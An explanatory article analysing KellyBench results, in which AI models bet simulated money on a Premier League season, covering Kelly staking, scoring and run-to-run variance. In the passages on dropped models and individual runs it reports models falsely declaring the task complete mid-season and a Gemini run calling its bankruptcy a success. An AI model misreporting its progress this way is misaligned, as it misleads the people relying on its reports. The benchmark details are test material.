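# KellyBench results by model, and how much they varied from run to run

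## How the KellyBench season works

KellyBench is a test in which an AI model receives a sum of simulated money and bets it, match by match, through the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League, the top division of English football. The fixtures, odds and results are historical. The models are large language models, programs that produce text and, in this test, can also write and run code. Each model's task is to grow its bankroll, the money it has left to bet with, as much as possible by the end of the season.

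General Reasoning, an AI company in London, built the test. Its chief executive, Ross Taylor, worked in quantitative finance and sports betting before moving into AI, according to a speaker profile, AI Engineer's *Ross Taylor*. The company's researchers, Grady, Parker and colleagues, set out the rules and results in *KellyBench* (2026). They wanted a task without a fixed right answer, in which a model has to forecast, decide how much to risk on the forecast, and change course when it loses. Chengxi Taylor, the company's president, gave a similar reason in a conference talk written up as AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026), saying that most tasks AI companies train for have the form "do this and fix that", which leaves only one or two acceptable solutions.

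The first results, released in early April 2026, covered eight models: GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from Google, Grok 4.20 from xAI, Trinity from the American company Arcee, and two Chinese models, GLM-5 from Z.ai and Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot. Each model attempted the season three times. A 30 April paper reports five attempts by each of five of these models.

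### One matchday

A matchday in KellyBench is a calendar date with at least one Premier League match. The 380 matches of the 2023–24 season were spread over 120 matchdays, so a model usually faces a few matches at once, and sometimes only one.

Before the first match, the model gets a set of files and a sandbox, an isolated computer with four processors, 16 GB of memory and the usual Python libraries for statistics. The files hold Premier League results back to 1993–94, with shots, corners and cards from 2000–01 and bookmakers' odds from 2002–03. A separate collection covers individual players in the main European leagues and cups from 2008 onwards, with line-ups, minutes, goals, tackles and, where available, expected goals, a statistic that rates each shot by how likely it was to go in. At the start, the files include nothing from the 2023–24 season. The sandbox has no internet connection,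 and a model that tries three times to get online forfeits its bankroll.

Each matchday then runs through the same cycle:

1. The model calls up the day's fixtures and the closing odds, the prices bookmakers offered shortly before kick-off.
2. It runs its forecasting code in the sandbox, or rewrites it.
3. It places bets. Five types are open on a match: home win, draw, away win, three or more goals in total ("over 2.5"), and two or fewer ("under 2.5"). Several bets on the same match are allowed.
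4. It asks to move on. The simulation settles the bets against the real results and updates the bankroll.
5. The day's results and player statistics arrive in the sandbox, where the model can use them to improve its forecasts.

Grady and colleagues print one such cycle in full, from a run by Claude Opus 4.6. The season opened on 11 August 2023 with a single match, between newly promoted Burnley and the champions, Manchester City. The model had already trained a forecasting program on ten seasons of matches. The program gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of winning, while the odds implied 12.5%. The model treated this gap as an opportunity and staked £17 on Burnley, £6 on a draw and £5 on fewer than three goals. City won 3–0, all three bets lost, and the bankroll fell from £220 to £192.

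The £220 is the actual starting sum. Grady and colleagues scale up most of their published figures as if every model had started with £100,000. On that scale, Opus lost about £12,700 on the match.

A model must place at least one bet on every matchday, and the simulation does not advance until it has. Grady and colleagues added this rule so that models would put effort into forecasting instead of sitting out the season. But a one-penny bet satisfies the rule, so a model that placed 120 of them and lost every one would be down only £1.20, or about 0.5% of its bankroll. Any model that could operate the tools could therefore finish with a return close to zero, even with no forecasting skill. A model that lost a tenth of its money had either chosen to risk that money or made a mistake in placing its bets.

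The other rule is that bets must follow from a systematic method, not a hunch. Models are told that they will be banned and lose their bankroll if they break it. The rule exists because the season ended before the models' training did, so they may have memorized some of the scores.

A full season takes between 500 and 1,000 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a script or placing a bet. That is too much for a model to process at once, so the software around it summarizes earlier work as the season goes on. In March, a model may be relying on a summary and its own saved files for a record of its September decisions.

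### Odds and the bookmaker's margin

KellyBench uses decimal odds, which give the total payout on a winning £1 bet, stake included. At odds of 8.0, a winning £1 bet on Burnley would pay £8, a profit of £7. Dividing one by the odds gives the implied probability, which is the chance of winning at which the bet would break even on average. For Burnley that is 1/8, or 12.5%. The implied probability is 18.2% for a draw, at odds of 5.5, and 75.2% for a City win, at 1.33.

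These three add up to 105.9%, although exactly one of the outcomes has to happen. The excess over 100% is the bookmaker's margin. Someone who bets 12.5p on Burnley, 18.2p on the draw and 75.2p on City pays about £1.06 in total and collects £1 whatever the result.

Across the test, the margin is about 5.3%, which Grady and colleagues describe as the middle of a range from 2% to 7%. At that margin, a bettor who covers every outcome pays £1.053 to get £1 back, losing about 5p per £1 staked. A single bet by someone who knows no more than the bookmaker loses the same proportion on average, if the bookmaker spreads the margin evenly over the outcomes.

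A bettor with no edge should expect to lose five pence per pound staked, so the total loss depends on how much they bet. Someone who stakes 5% of their bankroll on each of 120 matchdays should expect to lose about a quarter of one percent of it each time, and about 26% over the season. Someone who bets a penny each matchday should expect to lose 6p in total. Two models with no forecasting ability can therefore finish far apart because one bet more than the other.

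To make money, a bettor has to forecast better than the bookmaker by enough to overcome the bookmaker's margin. At odds of 2.0, for example, a bet is profitable on average only if the true chance of winning is above 50%, while the bookmaker's own estimate, with the margin removed, is around 47.5%.

These odds are hard to improve on. Line-ups are often public by kick-off, so closing odds can reflect news such as an injury to a key player. The models do not get the line-ups until after the match, and they also lack the tracking data on player positions that helps in judging a defence. Grady and colleagues concede both points and plan to use odds from betting exchanges in a future version, but they argue that a bettor does not need all the information behind the odds. The files include the odds, so a model can start from them and depart from them only where its own data adds something. Bill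 Benter did roughly this in Hong Kong horse racing, combining his own forecasts with the public's odds. The argument seems right, but it shows only that a profit is conceivable with these data, not how large a profit it is reasonable to expect.

### How much to stake

A bettor who has found odds that are too generous still has to decide how much to bet. KellyBench is named after the best-known answer, which comes from *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956). Kelly imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games in advance over an unreliable wire. Betting everything each time maximizes the expected winnings, but one wrong message loses the whole bankroll, and over enough games a wrong message is certain to come. Kelly therefore asked what share of the bankroll the gambler should bet to make it grow fastest over a long series of bets.

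For a bet that either wins or loses, the answer is

f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

where p is the probability of winning, r is the profit on a winning £1 (the decimal odds minus one), and f is the share of the bankroll to stake. With p = 0.55 and odds of 2.0, r is 1, and f = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. The bettor should stake 10%.

The top of the fraction is the edge, the expected profit per £1 staked, which here is 10p. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) summarises the rule as edge divided by odds. For a given edge, the stake shrinks as the odds lengthen. With an edge of 14p per £1, Ziemba gives a stake of 14% of the bankroll on an even-money bet and 2.8% on a 5–1 shot. If there is no edge, the formula gives zero or less, and the right stake is nothing (in KellyBench, a penny).

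The table below shows what happens to someone who stakes more than the formula recommends. Suppose a bettor starts with £100 and has a 55% chance of winning each of 120 even-money bets. The middle column shows the final amount if the bettor wins exactly the expected 66 bets, and the last column shows the average final amount over every possible sequence of wins and losses.

| Share staked each time | £100 after 66 wins and 54 losses | Average over all sequences |
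|---|---|---|
| 5% | £157 | £182 |
| 10% (Kelly) | £182 | £330 |
| 20% | £98 | £1,077 |
| 40% | £0.46 | £11,066 |

The bettor has an edge in every row, but gains nothing from it when staking 20% and ends up nearly broke when staking 40%. This happens because a loss does more damage than an equal percentage gain repairs. For example, losing 40% and then gaining 40% leaves 84% of the original sum. The average keeps rising only because a few very lucky sequences end in enormous fortunes, and someone who plays one season is unlikely to get one of them.

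The table also shows why many bettors use fractional Kelly, staking only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Betting half the Kelly amount gives about three quarters of the growth rate, with much smaller swings in the bankroll.

Another reason for caution is that p is only the bettor's estimate. Suppose a bettor believes the chance is 55% when it is really 47.5%, as the bookmaker estimates. The formula still recommends staking 10% of the bankroll. After 120 such bets, with the expected 57 wins, £100 would become £30. Opus made this kind of error in its bet on Burnley, where the staking code worked correctly but the probability it used was wrong. A 40.1% chance at odds of 8.0 would give an edge of about 220% and a full Kelly stake of almost a third of the bankroll. The program staked a quarter of that amount, which came to £17.

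Grady and colleagues express the general condition as a formula for the expected growth of the logarithm of the bankroll:

g = D(p\*‖q) − D(p\*‖p)

Here p\* is the set of true probabilities, q is the set implied by the odds, and p is the bettor's own estimates. D measures how far the second set in the brackets is from the first. Growth is positive only if the bettor's estimates are closer to the true probabilities than those implied by the odds are. The formula assumes the odds include no bookmaker's margin. If they do, the bettor's estimates must be closer by enough to cover the margin.

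### Why the score is a logarithm

After each matchday, KellyBench computes a reward, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the new bankroll to the old one. The rewards for a season add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the final bankroll to the starting one. Percentage changes do not add up this way. If a bankroll halves and then doubles, it is back where it started and the two rewards sum to zero, but the percentage changes, −50% and +100%, sum to +50%.

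Kelly's only stated reason for using the logarithm was that logarithms add over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. As a result, the strategy with the highest expected logarithm at each bet ends up ahead if the betting goes on long enough. He wrote that the choice had nothing to do with how much the gambler values money.

A season may not be long enough for a bettor with an edge to finish ahead reliably. Ziemba reports a simulation in which a bettor starts with 1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with a 14% edge, staking the Kelly amount every time. The bettor finished ahead in 870 of 1,000 repetitions, but ended the worst one with 18. With half the Kelly stake, the bettor finished ahead in 954 repetitions and ended the worst one with 145. KellyBench has 120 matchdays, and its models can't count on a 14% edge.

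For their headline results, Grady and colleagues report each model's return, the percentage change in its bankroll from start to finish, averaged over its runs. The reward is logarithmic, so a model that doubled its money in one run and halved it in another would have an average return of +25% but an average reward of zero. Ruin, the loss of the whole bankroll, counts as −100% in an average of returns but as negative infinity on the logarithmic scale.

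### What counts as a run

A run is one complete attempt by a model at the season. Grady and colleagues call it a seed, after the number that starts a random-number generator. Every run starts with £220 and the same files and tools, and has the same fixtures, odds and results in the same order. A model's bets don't move the odds, though large bets would in a real market. Two runs that placed identical bets would therefore finish with identical bankrolls.

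Runs differ because a language model's output is partly random. Given the same instructions, the same model will write different forecasting code, pick different matches and stake different amounts on each attempt. Small differences can grow, since a model that stakes a share of its bankroll will bet more in October if lucky bets in August increased that bankroll. But the results of the 380 matches stay the same, however many more runs there are.

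Grady and colleagues say one run with a model of GPT-5.4's level costs about $2,000, or roughly $10,000 for five. They give this expense as one reason for testing on a single season.

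## Results by model, in three runs and in five

In Grady and colleagues' five-run paper of 30 April, all five models lost money on average, with mean returns ranging from −7.9% for GPT-5.4 to −89.6% for Kimi K2.5. The table also shows each model's best and worst run, how many of its five runs ended in ruin, and how many bets it placed in an average run.

| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Ruined runs | Bets per run |
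|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | 202 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | 221 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | 360 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | 178 |

Three of the 25 runs made money, one each by GPT-5.4, Gemini and Opus. Six ended in ruin. The 25 runs lost 45% on average. A model that bet only a penny each matchday, without forecasting anything, would have ranked first in this table.

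Gemini's loss comes mostly from ruin. The two runs that didn't end in ruin returned +33.7% and −63.6%, an average of −15%, which is only a few points worse than Opus. Kimi would be last even without its ruined runs, because the other three lost 83% on average.

The number of bets explains little about the results, since a penny bet and a £50 bet each count as one. Opus and GLM-5 placed about the same number, but GLM-5 lost more than four times as much.

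GPT-5.4's figure of 115 also can't include every bet in five complete seasons, because each season requires at least 120. In one run, GPT-5.4 staked only a penny on 60% of matchdays, and Grady and colleagues may have excluded such bets. If they included them, at least one GPT-5.4 run stopped before the end of the season.

### The order at the top

In the three-run release of early April, Opus came first and GPT-5.4 second. AI Directory, a listings site for AI software, summarized a Financial Times article on the release and gave average losses of 11% for Opus and 13.6% for GPT-5.4. A market-news article, Webull's *AI Can Code, But It Can't Bet* (2026), also put Opus first with a loss of 11%. The next table compares the three-run and five-run averages for the models whose three-run figures appear in these reports or can be calculated from them.

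| Model | Mean of three runs | Mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11% | −11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | −13.6% | −7.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −43.3% or −55.4% (inferred) | −66.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | nearly −90% or −100%, depending on the report | no result |

AI Directory gave no average for Gemini, but mentioned one run with a 33.7% profit and another that went to zero. Gemini's five returns in the later paper are +33.7%, −63.6% and three of −100%. The third run in the first release therefore returned either −63.6%, for an average of −43.3%, or −100%, for an average of −55.4%. In both cases, the two later runs did worse than the average of the first three.

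Opus's result hardly changed between the two versions. The change at the top came from GPT-5.4, whose mean improved by 5.7 percentage points when Grady and colleagues added two runs.

GPT-5.4 leads the five-run results by 3.3 points. Each run counts for a fifth of the mean, so a single GPT-5.4 run finishing 16.5 points lower, or about £36 on the starting bankroll of £220, would have erased the lead. Opus had an even smaller lead in the three-run results, which would have been erased if one GPT-5.4 run had finished with about £17 more.

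GPT-5.4 also leads on KellyBench's own logarithmic reward. Opus's average log return over its five runs is equivalent to losing 14.1% in every run. Grady and colleagues publish only GPT-5.4's best and worst returns, but the other three must add up to about −40.9 points and none was a profit, so GPT-5.4's equivalent loss is between 10.3% and 11.1%. GLM-5, Gemini and Kimi cannot be ranked on this scale because each had at least one ruined run.

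However, Opus comes out ahead if one leaves out each model's best and worst runs. The remaining three runs average −11.0% for Opus and −13.6% for GPT-5.4, the same averages as in the first release.

### Which runs came later

That match suggests that the two runs added for each model were its best and its worst, though Grady and colleagues do not identify the added runs. This inference assumes that they kept the original three runs and made two more, which fits their statement that they increased the number of runs from three to five.

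The calculation for Opus starts with its average final bankroll of £88,771, a mean return of −11.23%. Five returns with that mean must add up to about −56.1 points. Four of them appear in the paper:

+21.5 − 0.3 − 13.8 − 44.7 = −37.3

The fifth must therefore be about −18.8%. There are ten ways to choose three of these five runs, and only one of them gives an average that rounds to −11%:

(−0.3 − 13.8 − 18.8) / 3 = −11.0

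The nearest alternative averages −12.3%. The added runs would then be the +21.5% and the −44.7%.

GPT-5.4's totals are enough to identify its two added runs. Three runs averaging −13.6% add up to −40.8 points, and five averaging −7.94% add up to −39.7, so the added runs must have contributed about +1.1 points between them. At least one of them must therefore have been profitable, and GPT-5.4 had only one profitable run, which returned +34.1%. The other added run must have returned about −33%, which matches GPT-5.4's worst run, at −32.9%.

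Two phrases in the paper's appendix also appear to be left over from the first release. Grady and colleagues call the Opus run that lost £28 on Burnley against Manchester City the model's "best seed", with a return of −0.2%. That can't be right if another Opus run returned +21.5%, but it would fit a first release in which all three Opus runs lost money. They also describe Gemini's +33.7% as the best single result in the benchmark. GPT-5.4's +34.1% in the main table is higher, so the description is out of date if the GPT-5.4 run came later.

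The appendix makes another claim that does not match the table, and the earlier version does not explain this mismatch. Grady and colleagues call Opus the only model to avoid ruin in all five runs. But GPT-5.4 also avoided it, as they write in their account of that model, and its worst run lost less than the worst Opus run. The table is more reliable on both points, because its best and worst returns agree with the results listed in the main text.

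If the inference is right, the first release made Opus look much steadier than it was. Its three runs would have lost between 0.3% and 18.8%, a range of less than 19 points. The five runs span 66 points, from a decent profit to the loss of nearly half the bankroll. The Opus mean stayed almost the same only because one added run was 32.5 points above the old average and the other was 33.7 below it. GPT-5.4 moved into first place only because its good added run was 47.7 points above its old average, while its bad one was just 19.3 below.

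Only one of the first 15 runs by these five models, a Gemini run, made money, compared with two of the next ten.

Both leading models got their best and worst results in the two added runs, which is a little odd. If all five runs took place under the same conditions, any two were equally likely to be the best and worst, so the chance that the last two would be was one in ten for each model and one in a hundred for both. A change in the software or the models between the versions could have made results more variable, but Grady and colleagues mention no such change. The pattern may simply be a coincidence. Gemini does not share it, since its best run was among the first three, and a pattern found only after looking through the results is weaker evidence than its odds suggest.

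### Grok 4.20, Trinity and Flash Lite

The five-run paper drops three of the original eight models from its main results: Grok 4.20, Trinity and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Grady and colleagues say they dropped them because the models could not complete the season reliably.

Grok went bankrupt in one of its three runs. In the other two, it got stuck in loops and declared the task complete before the season ended. Trinity placed no bets in two of its three runs because it either did not find the betting tools or did not call them correctly. The simulation doesn't advance without a bet, so those two runs presumably ended on the opening matchday with the full £220.

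There is no such description of Flash Lite. Grady and colleagues give a general reason for dropping all three models, but when they explain the change from three runs to five in the appendix, they name only Grok and Trinity as models that struggled to finish. AI Directory reported that all eight models lost money on average, which would include Flash Lite. So it is unclear whether Flash Lite failed to operate the simulation or completed it and bet badly.

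Press accounts differ on how much Grok lost. AI Directory reported that it "lost everything", while Webull put its loss at nearly 90% and ranked it last. Neither explains how it counted the two runs that Grok abandoned, although the size of the loss depends heavily on this.

### Scoring a run that stops early

Suppose a model declares the season finished in November, with £150 of its £220 left. One could record the 32% loss, count the run as a ruin because the model was supposed to bet until May, or leave the run out and average the others.

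The choice makes a large difference for Grok and Trinity. Grady and colleagues do not publish the bankrolls at which Grok stopped or the return of Trinity's third run, so the table below gives ranges, assuming that none of these runs made a profit.

| Treatment of an unfinished run | Grok 4.20 | Trinity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the bankroll at the point where it stopped | −33% to −100% | 0% to −33% |
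| Count it as ruin | −100% | −67% to −100% |
| Leave it out | −100%, from one run | the return of one run |

Both press figures for Grok are possible under these rules. An average loss of 90% would mean that the two abandoned runs had lost an average of 85% by the time they stopped. An average loss of 100% could come from counting those two runs as ruined or from leaving them out.

KellyBench's reward formula favours keeping the bankroll. A run that stops early earns nothing more, but it isn't penalised for the matchdays it misses. A Trinity run with no bets would score zero, which is higher than 22 of the 25 runs in the main results, because those 22 lost money.

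The test's rules are meant to stop models from sitting out the season, but this result suggests that a model could avoid the betting requirement by refusing to start. It would finish with only slightly more money than a model that bet a penny each time. The penny bettor, however, would have operated the simulation for 120 matchdays, while Trinity never got past the first.

Counting an unfinished run as ruin would remove that advantage, and the rules already set the same penalty for betting on hunches. But −100% would then cover both a model that lost all its money by staking it on one match and a model that still had its money because it couldn't find the betting tool. Anyone who had really entrusted the second model with £220 would get it all back.

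Leaving out unfinished runs keeps the returns comparable but ignores a failure that matters in practice. It can also make a model's results look better than they were. If a model tended to stop early after heavy losses, only its luckier runs would be counted.

It would probably be cleanest to publish both the share of runs each model completed and its return in those runs. Nobody would then have to decide how many percentage points to assign to a missing matchday. Ruined runs would count as completed, since the model played until it had nothing left to bet. On that basis, Grok would have one completed run out of three, with a return of −100%, and Trinity would have at most one out of three.

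Grady and colleagues dropped whole models, which is a blunter approach than leaving out individual runs. Dropping Trinity is easy to defend, because two runs without a bet contain no information about betting skill. Dropping Grok is harder to defend, because the models that stayed in made some of the same mistakes. In eight of the 25 main runs, the model declared the task complete while the season was still running, and in 13 it failed to use the betting tools correctly at some point. In one run, Kimi announced the end of the season 39 times. The difference seems to be that these models carried on afterwards and Grok did not.

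Even the distinction between finished and unfinished seasons is unclear. Grady and colleagues describe a Kimi run that went 18 matchdays without a bet, although by their description of the tools, the simulation cannot advance without one. In another Kimi run, a fault ended the session, yet "forced minimum bets" reduced the bankroll to £25 by the end of the season. They don't explain what placed those bets. If the software could continue Kimi's run to the end of the season, the same treatment might have given Grok two finished seasons, with bankrolls close to the ones it stopped with.

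The omissions matter little for the main finding. All five remaining models lost money on average, and the top two would be the same if Grok were included at any figure reported in the press. Only Trinity could substantially change the ranking. If its unfinished runs kept their bankrolls, it would finish third or higher, ahead of GLM-5, and it could come first if its remaining run lost little enough.

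The omissions change how often these models appear to fail. In at least four of the first release's 24 runs, or one in six, the model stopped without either finishing the season or going broke. The main table in the five-run paper has no such category, so a reader who sees only that table learns that models bet badly but could easily miss that two of the original eight could barely take part. Having fewer models also reduces the number of pairs to compare from 28 to ten, which makes the statistical correction for multiple comparisons less severe.

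## What happened in individual runs

The 25 runs by the five main models began in much the same way, with the model writing a forecasting program and trying it on past seasons. After that they went very differently. Grady and colleagues describe 20 of them in enough detail to follow. The table lists the known returns of each model's runs.

| Model | Returns of the five runs, best to worst |
|---|---|
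| GPT-5.4 | +34.1%, three losses averaging 13.6%, −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +21.5%, −0.3%, −13.8%, −18.8%, −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −14.3%, −29.7%, −51.9%, −62.1%, −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +33.7%, −63.6%, −100%, −100%, −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −77.7%, −82%, −89%, −100%, −100% |

GLM-5's −51.9% is its total minus its four known runs. Opus's −18.8% was calculated the same way. Kimi's −82% and −89% come from final bankrolls of £40 and £25. All amounts below are in the simulation's actual pounds, so every run started with £220.

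### GPT-5.4

One GPT-5.4 run made about 160 tool calls before it placed a bet. Its forecasts came from logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The inputs included each team's recent form and its Elo rating, a score that rises after a win and falls after a defeat, with larger changes for surprising results. GPT-5.4 tested the regression by repeatedly training it on matches up to a certain date and forecasting the matches that followed, moving the date forward each time. As in real betting, the forecasts used only results from earlier matches.

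The model then compared its program's forecasts with the bookmakers' odds by log loss, which for each match is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. Lower scores are better. A forecast that gave the actual result 50% scores 0.69, and one that gave it 10% scores 2.30. Giving a third each to home win, draw and away win scores 1.10 on every match. GPT-5.4's program averaged 0.974 and the odds averaged 0.971, which means that the program typically gave the actual result a chance of about 37.8%, and the odds gave it 37.9%.

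That is respectable forecasting, but not good enough to bet on. The model concluded that it had no edge and bet a penny on 60% of matchdays, so nearly all of its loss came from the other 48 or so. Grady and colleagues write that the model protected its money at the cost of any upside, but a bettor without an edge has no upside on average. The model would have lost less if it had reached its conclusion sooner.

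Another run chose between four betting rules by keeping a running total of each rule's returns and following whichever was ahead. Statisticians call this kind of method a bandit because it resembles a gambler working out which of several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", pays best. Grady and colleagues consider it the most sophisticated of GPT-5.4's strategies. The run lost 32.9%, the worst result of the five.

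A bandit can help if one rule is better than the others and there are enough bets to find out which. If all four rules lose 5p per £1 on average, any way of switching between them also loses 5p per £1 on average, because a rule that was lucky in August is no more likely than the others to win in September.

The most profitable run in the benchmark, at +34.1%, used a simpler method. It combined logistic regression with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about a match. It staked a flat 8% of its bankroll on each bet. The bankroll peaked at £496 before the model lost ten bets in a row between March and April. Ten losses of 8% reduce a bankroll by 57%.

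An £8.64 bet at odds of 10.0 on Arsenal's home match against Aston Villa rescued the run. If the stake was 8% of the bankroll, the model had about £108 left, less than a quarter of its peak. The bet paid £86.40, so it must have been on Villa, who won 2–0 although Arsenal were second in the table. According to Sky Sports' *Arsenal vs Aston Villa* (2024), the match was goalless until Leon Bailey scored in the 84th minute, and Ollie Watkins scored the second goal two minutes later.

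Suppose Arsenal had held on for a draw and every other bet in the run had stayed the same. The run ended with £295.00, so it would have ended with £208.60 instead, a loss of 5.2%. GPT-5.4's five returns add up to −39.7 points. Replacing +34.1 with −5.2 gives:

(−39.7 − 34.1 − 5.2) / 5 = −15.8

GPT-5.4 would have averaged about −16%, well behind Opus at −11.2%.

Leaving the other bets unchanged understates the effect of losing this bet. The model staked a share of its bankroll, so a loss would also have shrunk every later bet. The win raised the bankroll from £108 to about £186, while a loss would have reduced it to £99. Later bets would then have been 53% as large, the run would have ended with about £158, and GPT-5.4's mean would have been about −20%.

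At odds of 10.0, the bookmaker gave Villa at most a one in ten chance. The calculation shows that the order of the two leading models depended on the last ten minutes of one football match. It doesn't show that Opus is the better bettor, because Opus must have had some lucky wins too, and there is no published list of them to subtract.

The size of the stake is also hard to justify, even though the bet won. Under the Kelly formula, staking 8% at odds of 10.0 requires a 17.2% chance of winning, which is an edge of 72p per £1. At odds of 2.0, the same stake requires a 54% chance, which is an edge of only 8p. Staking a flat 8% at any odds therefore means betting far too much on outsiders, unless the bettor has found one with an extraordinary edge.

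### Claude Opus 4.6

The stake for Opus's opening-night bet on Burnley, to which its program gave a 40.1% chance at odds of 8.0, came from the Kelly formula:

f = (7 × 0.401 − 0.599) / 7 = 0.315

A full Kelly bet would have been 31.5% of the bankroll, or £69. The program used quarter Kelly, so it staked 7.9%, or £17.35, rounded to £17. The same calculation gives £5.86 for the draw, which the program rounded to £6, and £4.08 for fewer than three goals, on which it staked £5. The extra pound probably came from a minimum stake. Grady and colleagues note that a minimum stake of £2 to £5 set the size of many of Opus's bets, so the amounts often had little to do with Kelly.

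After losing all three bets, the model looked for the cause. The program used gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its forecasts depended mostly on how often home teams win, so it gave Burnley, who were at home, close to an average home team's chance of winning, whoever they were playing.

The model replaced the program with one that estimates how many goals each team will score. Such a program uses the Poisson distribution, a formula that converts an expected number of goals, such as 1.4, into the chances of scoring none, one, two and so on. Combining these chances for both teams gives the probabilities of a win, draw or loss. The model then moved these probabilities part of the way towards those implied by the odds, a technique called shrinkage.

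Shrinkage helps by reducing the stake when the model's forecast is too high. The real weights are not public, but if the model had given a weight of one fifth to its own Burnley forecast and four fifths to the bookmaker's estimate (about 11.8% with the margin removed), Burnley's chance would have come out at 17.5%. That is still too high, but the quarter-Kelly stake would have fallen from £17 to £3.

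The bankroll fell to £135 before recovering to £219, for a return of −0.3%. Grady and colleagues call this the most impressive self-correction in the benchmark. The diagnosis and the repair were both right, and most runs did not manage both. But luck probably explains much of the recovery, because the bankroll rose by 62% from its lowest point, far more than one would expect from a method that stays close to the bookmaker's estimates. Any recovery also looks better when measured from the lowest point.

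Opus used the same code from August to May in its one profitable run, which ended at +21.5%. The code combined a random forest with logistic regression and capped quarter-Kelly stakes at 8% of the bankroll.

Before the season started, this program's backtest showed a return of 9,858%, enough to turn £220 into almost £22,000. A professional would have taken that as proof of a mistake. The cause was data leakage, which here meant that the program was tested on matches whose results had already helped shape its forecasts. The model had included a calibration step, which adjusts a program's raw probabilities so that, for example, events it rates at 30% happen about 30% of the time. It ran this step on all the training matches, including those it then used for the backtest.

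In the real simulation the program ended with £267. Grady and colleagues credit its cautious stakes for this profit. Small stakes can explain why a run with a broken backtest did not lose much, but they can't make losing bets profitable. The profit must have come from an edge or from luck, and the broken backtest can't help show which.

In the run that lost 13.8%, the model found in its backtest that betting on draws would have returned a 15.4% profit when it estimated an expected payout above £1.20 per £1 staked. It bet on only ten draws all season. It seems to have failed to follow through on this finding, although a profit confined to one part of a backtest is often due to chance, and ten bets are too few to show whether this one was.

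In several Opus runs, the model also identified errors in its forecasts for the three newly promoted teams, Burnley, Luton and Sheffield United. In one case, it reasoned that its apparent edge on Burnley was implausible given the team's players, but bet on Burnley anyway because it was supposed to follow its program.

Grady and colleagues count this as a failure to act on a correct diagnosis. The rule against betting on hunches makes the failure more understandable, since skipping a bet because it seems wrong arguably breaks that rule. The models could have stayed within the rules by changing the program to treat all promoted teams with more caution, as the −0.3% run in effect did when it moved its forecasts towards the odds. In the other runs where the model spotted the problem, it seems to have considered only following the program or overruling it.

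The worst Opus run, at −44.7%, gets no description beyond its return.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Gemini's +33.7% run used two gradient-boosting programs and was the only Gemini run to retrain, which it did every day on the latest results. It also bet cautiously, staking a small fraction of the Kelly amount.

Its staking code mistakenly calculated each bet as a share of a fixed £200 instead of the current bankroll. A 2% bet was always £4, whether the bankroll was £100 or £300. As the bankroll grew, the bets did not grow with it, and if it had shrunk, they would have become dangerously large relative to what was left.

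Grady and colleagues call this a critical flaw because it prevented the winnings from compounding. It can't have cost much in this run, though. The profit was £74, or 37% of the £200 on which the program based its stakes. If the program had staked the same percentages of its real bankroll on the same bets, compounding could have raised the return to 45% at most, and only if the profit had arrived in small, steady amounts. With large swings, the corrected code might have earned less than the faulty code.

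In the run that lost 63.6%, the model trained a random forest only on five columns of bookmakers' odds. The odds already reflect the bookmakers' forecasts. A program with no other inputs might find a consistent bias in them, but any other disagreement with them is noise. The model bet where the disagreement was largest, so it selected the program's biggest errors. Opus had a milder form of this problem because some of its programs also used the odds as inputs and then compared their forecasts with the same odds. Opus noticed this circularity but did not fix it.

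Early in this run, Gemini also put £100, nearly half of the starting bankroll, on a single bet and got lucky, but the win did not help it. The model set its strategy on the second matchday and did not change it for the rest of the season.

The other three runs ended in ruin, each in a different way. Always staking the same small share of the bankroll would not have led to ruin, because the stakes shrink with the bankroll and it never quite reaches zero.

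- **No minimum edge.** One model combined Elo ratings with logistic regression and did not require a bet to have any particular expected profit. On the second matchday it placed 13 bets at once, worth 38% of its bankroll. Twenty teams can play at most ten matches in a day, so some of these bets must have been on the same match. The bankroll never recovered.
- **A negative minimum edge.** Another model had a minimum and deliberately lowered it to −10%. It was now willing to place bets on which its own program expected to lose up to 10p per £1. Picking bets at random would have cost about 5p. Once bankrupt, it could not place the bet it needed to move on, so it checked the fixtures and its empty account over and over, for about 3,500 lines of output.
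- **Fixed stakes.** The third model bet a flat £10 each time, using a random forest with nine inputs that it never updated. Ten pounds was 4.5% of the starting bankroll, but half of the last £20. The model had written code for Kelly staking and did not run it. It described its bankruptcy as having "successfully met the system's objective".

These runs didn't need worse football forecasts than the others to go broke, although their forecasts may well have been bad too. In the −63.6% run, the model won a lucky £100 bet, but it would have had only £120 left if the bet had lost.

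### GLM-5

GLM-5 wrote more about its own mistakes than any other model did, and it was often right. In its best run, which lost 14.3%, it wrote three self-critiques that listed the same faults: the program assumed that 25% of all matches end in a draw, overestimated home advantage, and made inaccurate forecasts for promoted teams. When the bankroll was down to about £97, GLM-5 wrote that home teams it had given a 40% chance were winning only about 30% of the time. It did not fix any of these problems in the program.

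The program's assumed 25% chance of a draw was close to the historical average, which Grady and colleagues give as 97 draws a season, or 25.5% of matches. There were 82 in 2023–24, or 21.6%. But the program used the same figure for every match, while draws are less likely when one team is much stronger, and the odds reflect this. At odds above 4.0, the implied chance of a draw is below 25%, so the program would calculate an expected profit from backing the draw in every such match. For Burnley against Manchester City, where the draw was at 5.5, that profit would have been 37p per £1 staked. The error therefore leads the program to bet on draws in mismatches, where they are least likely.

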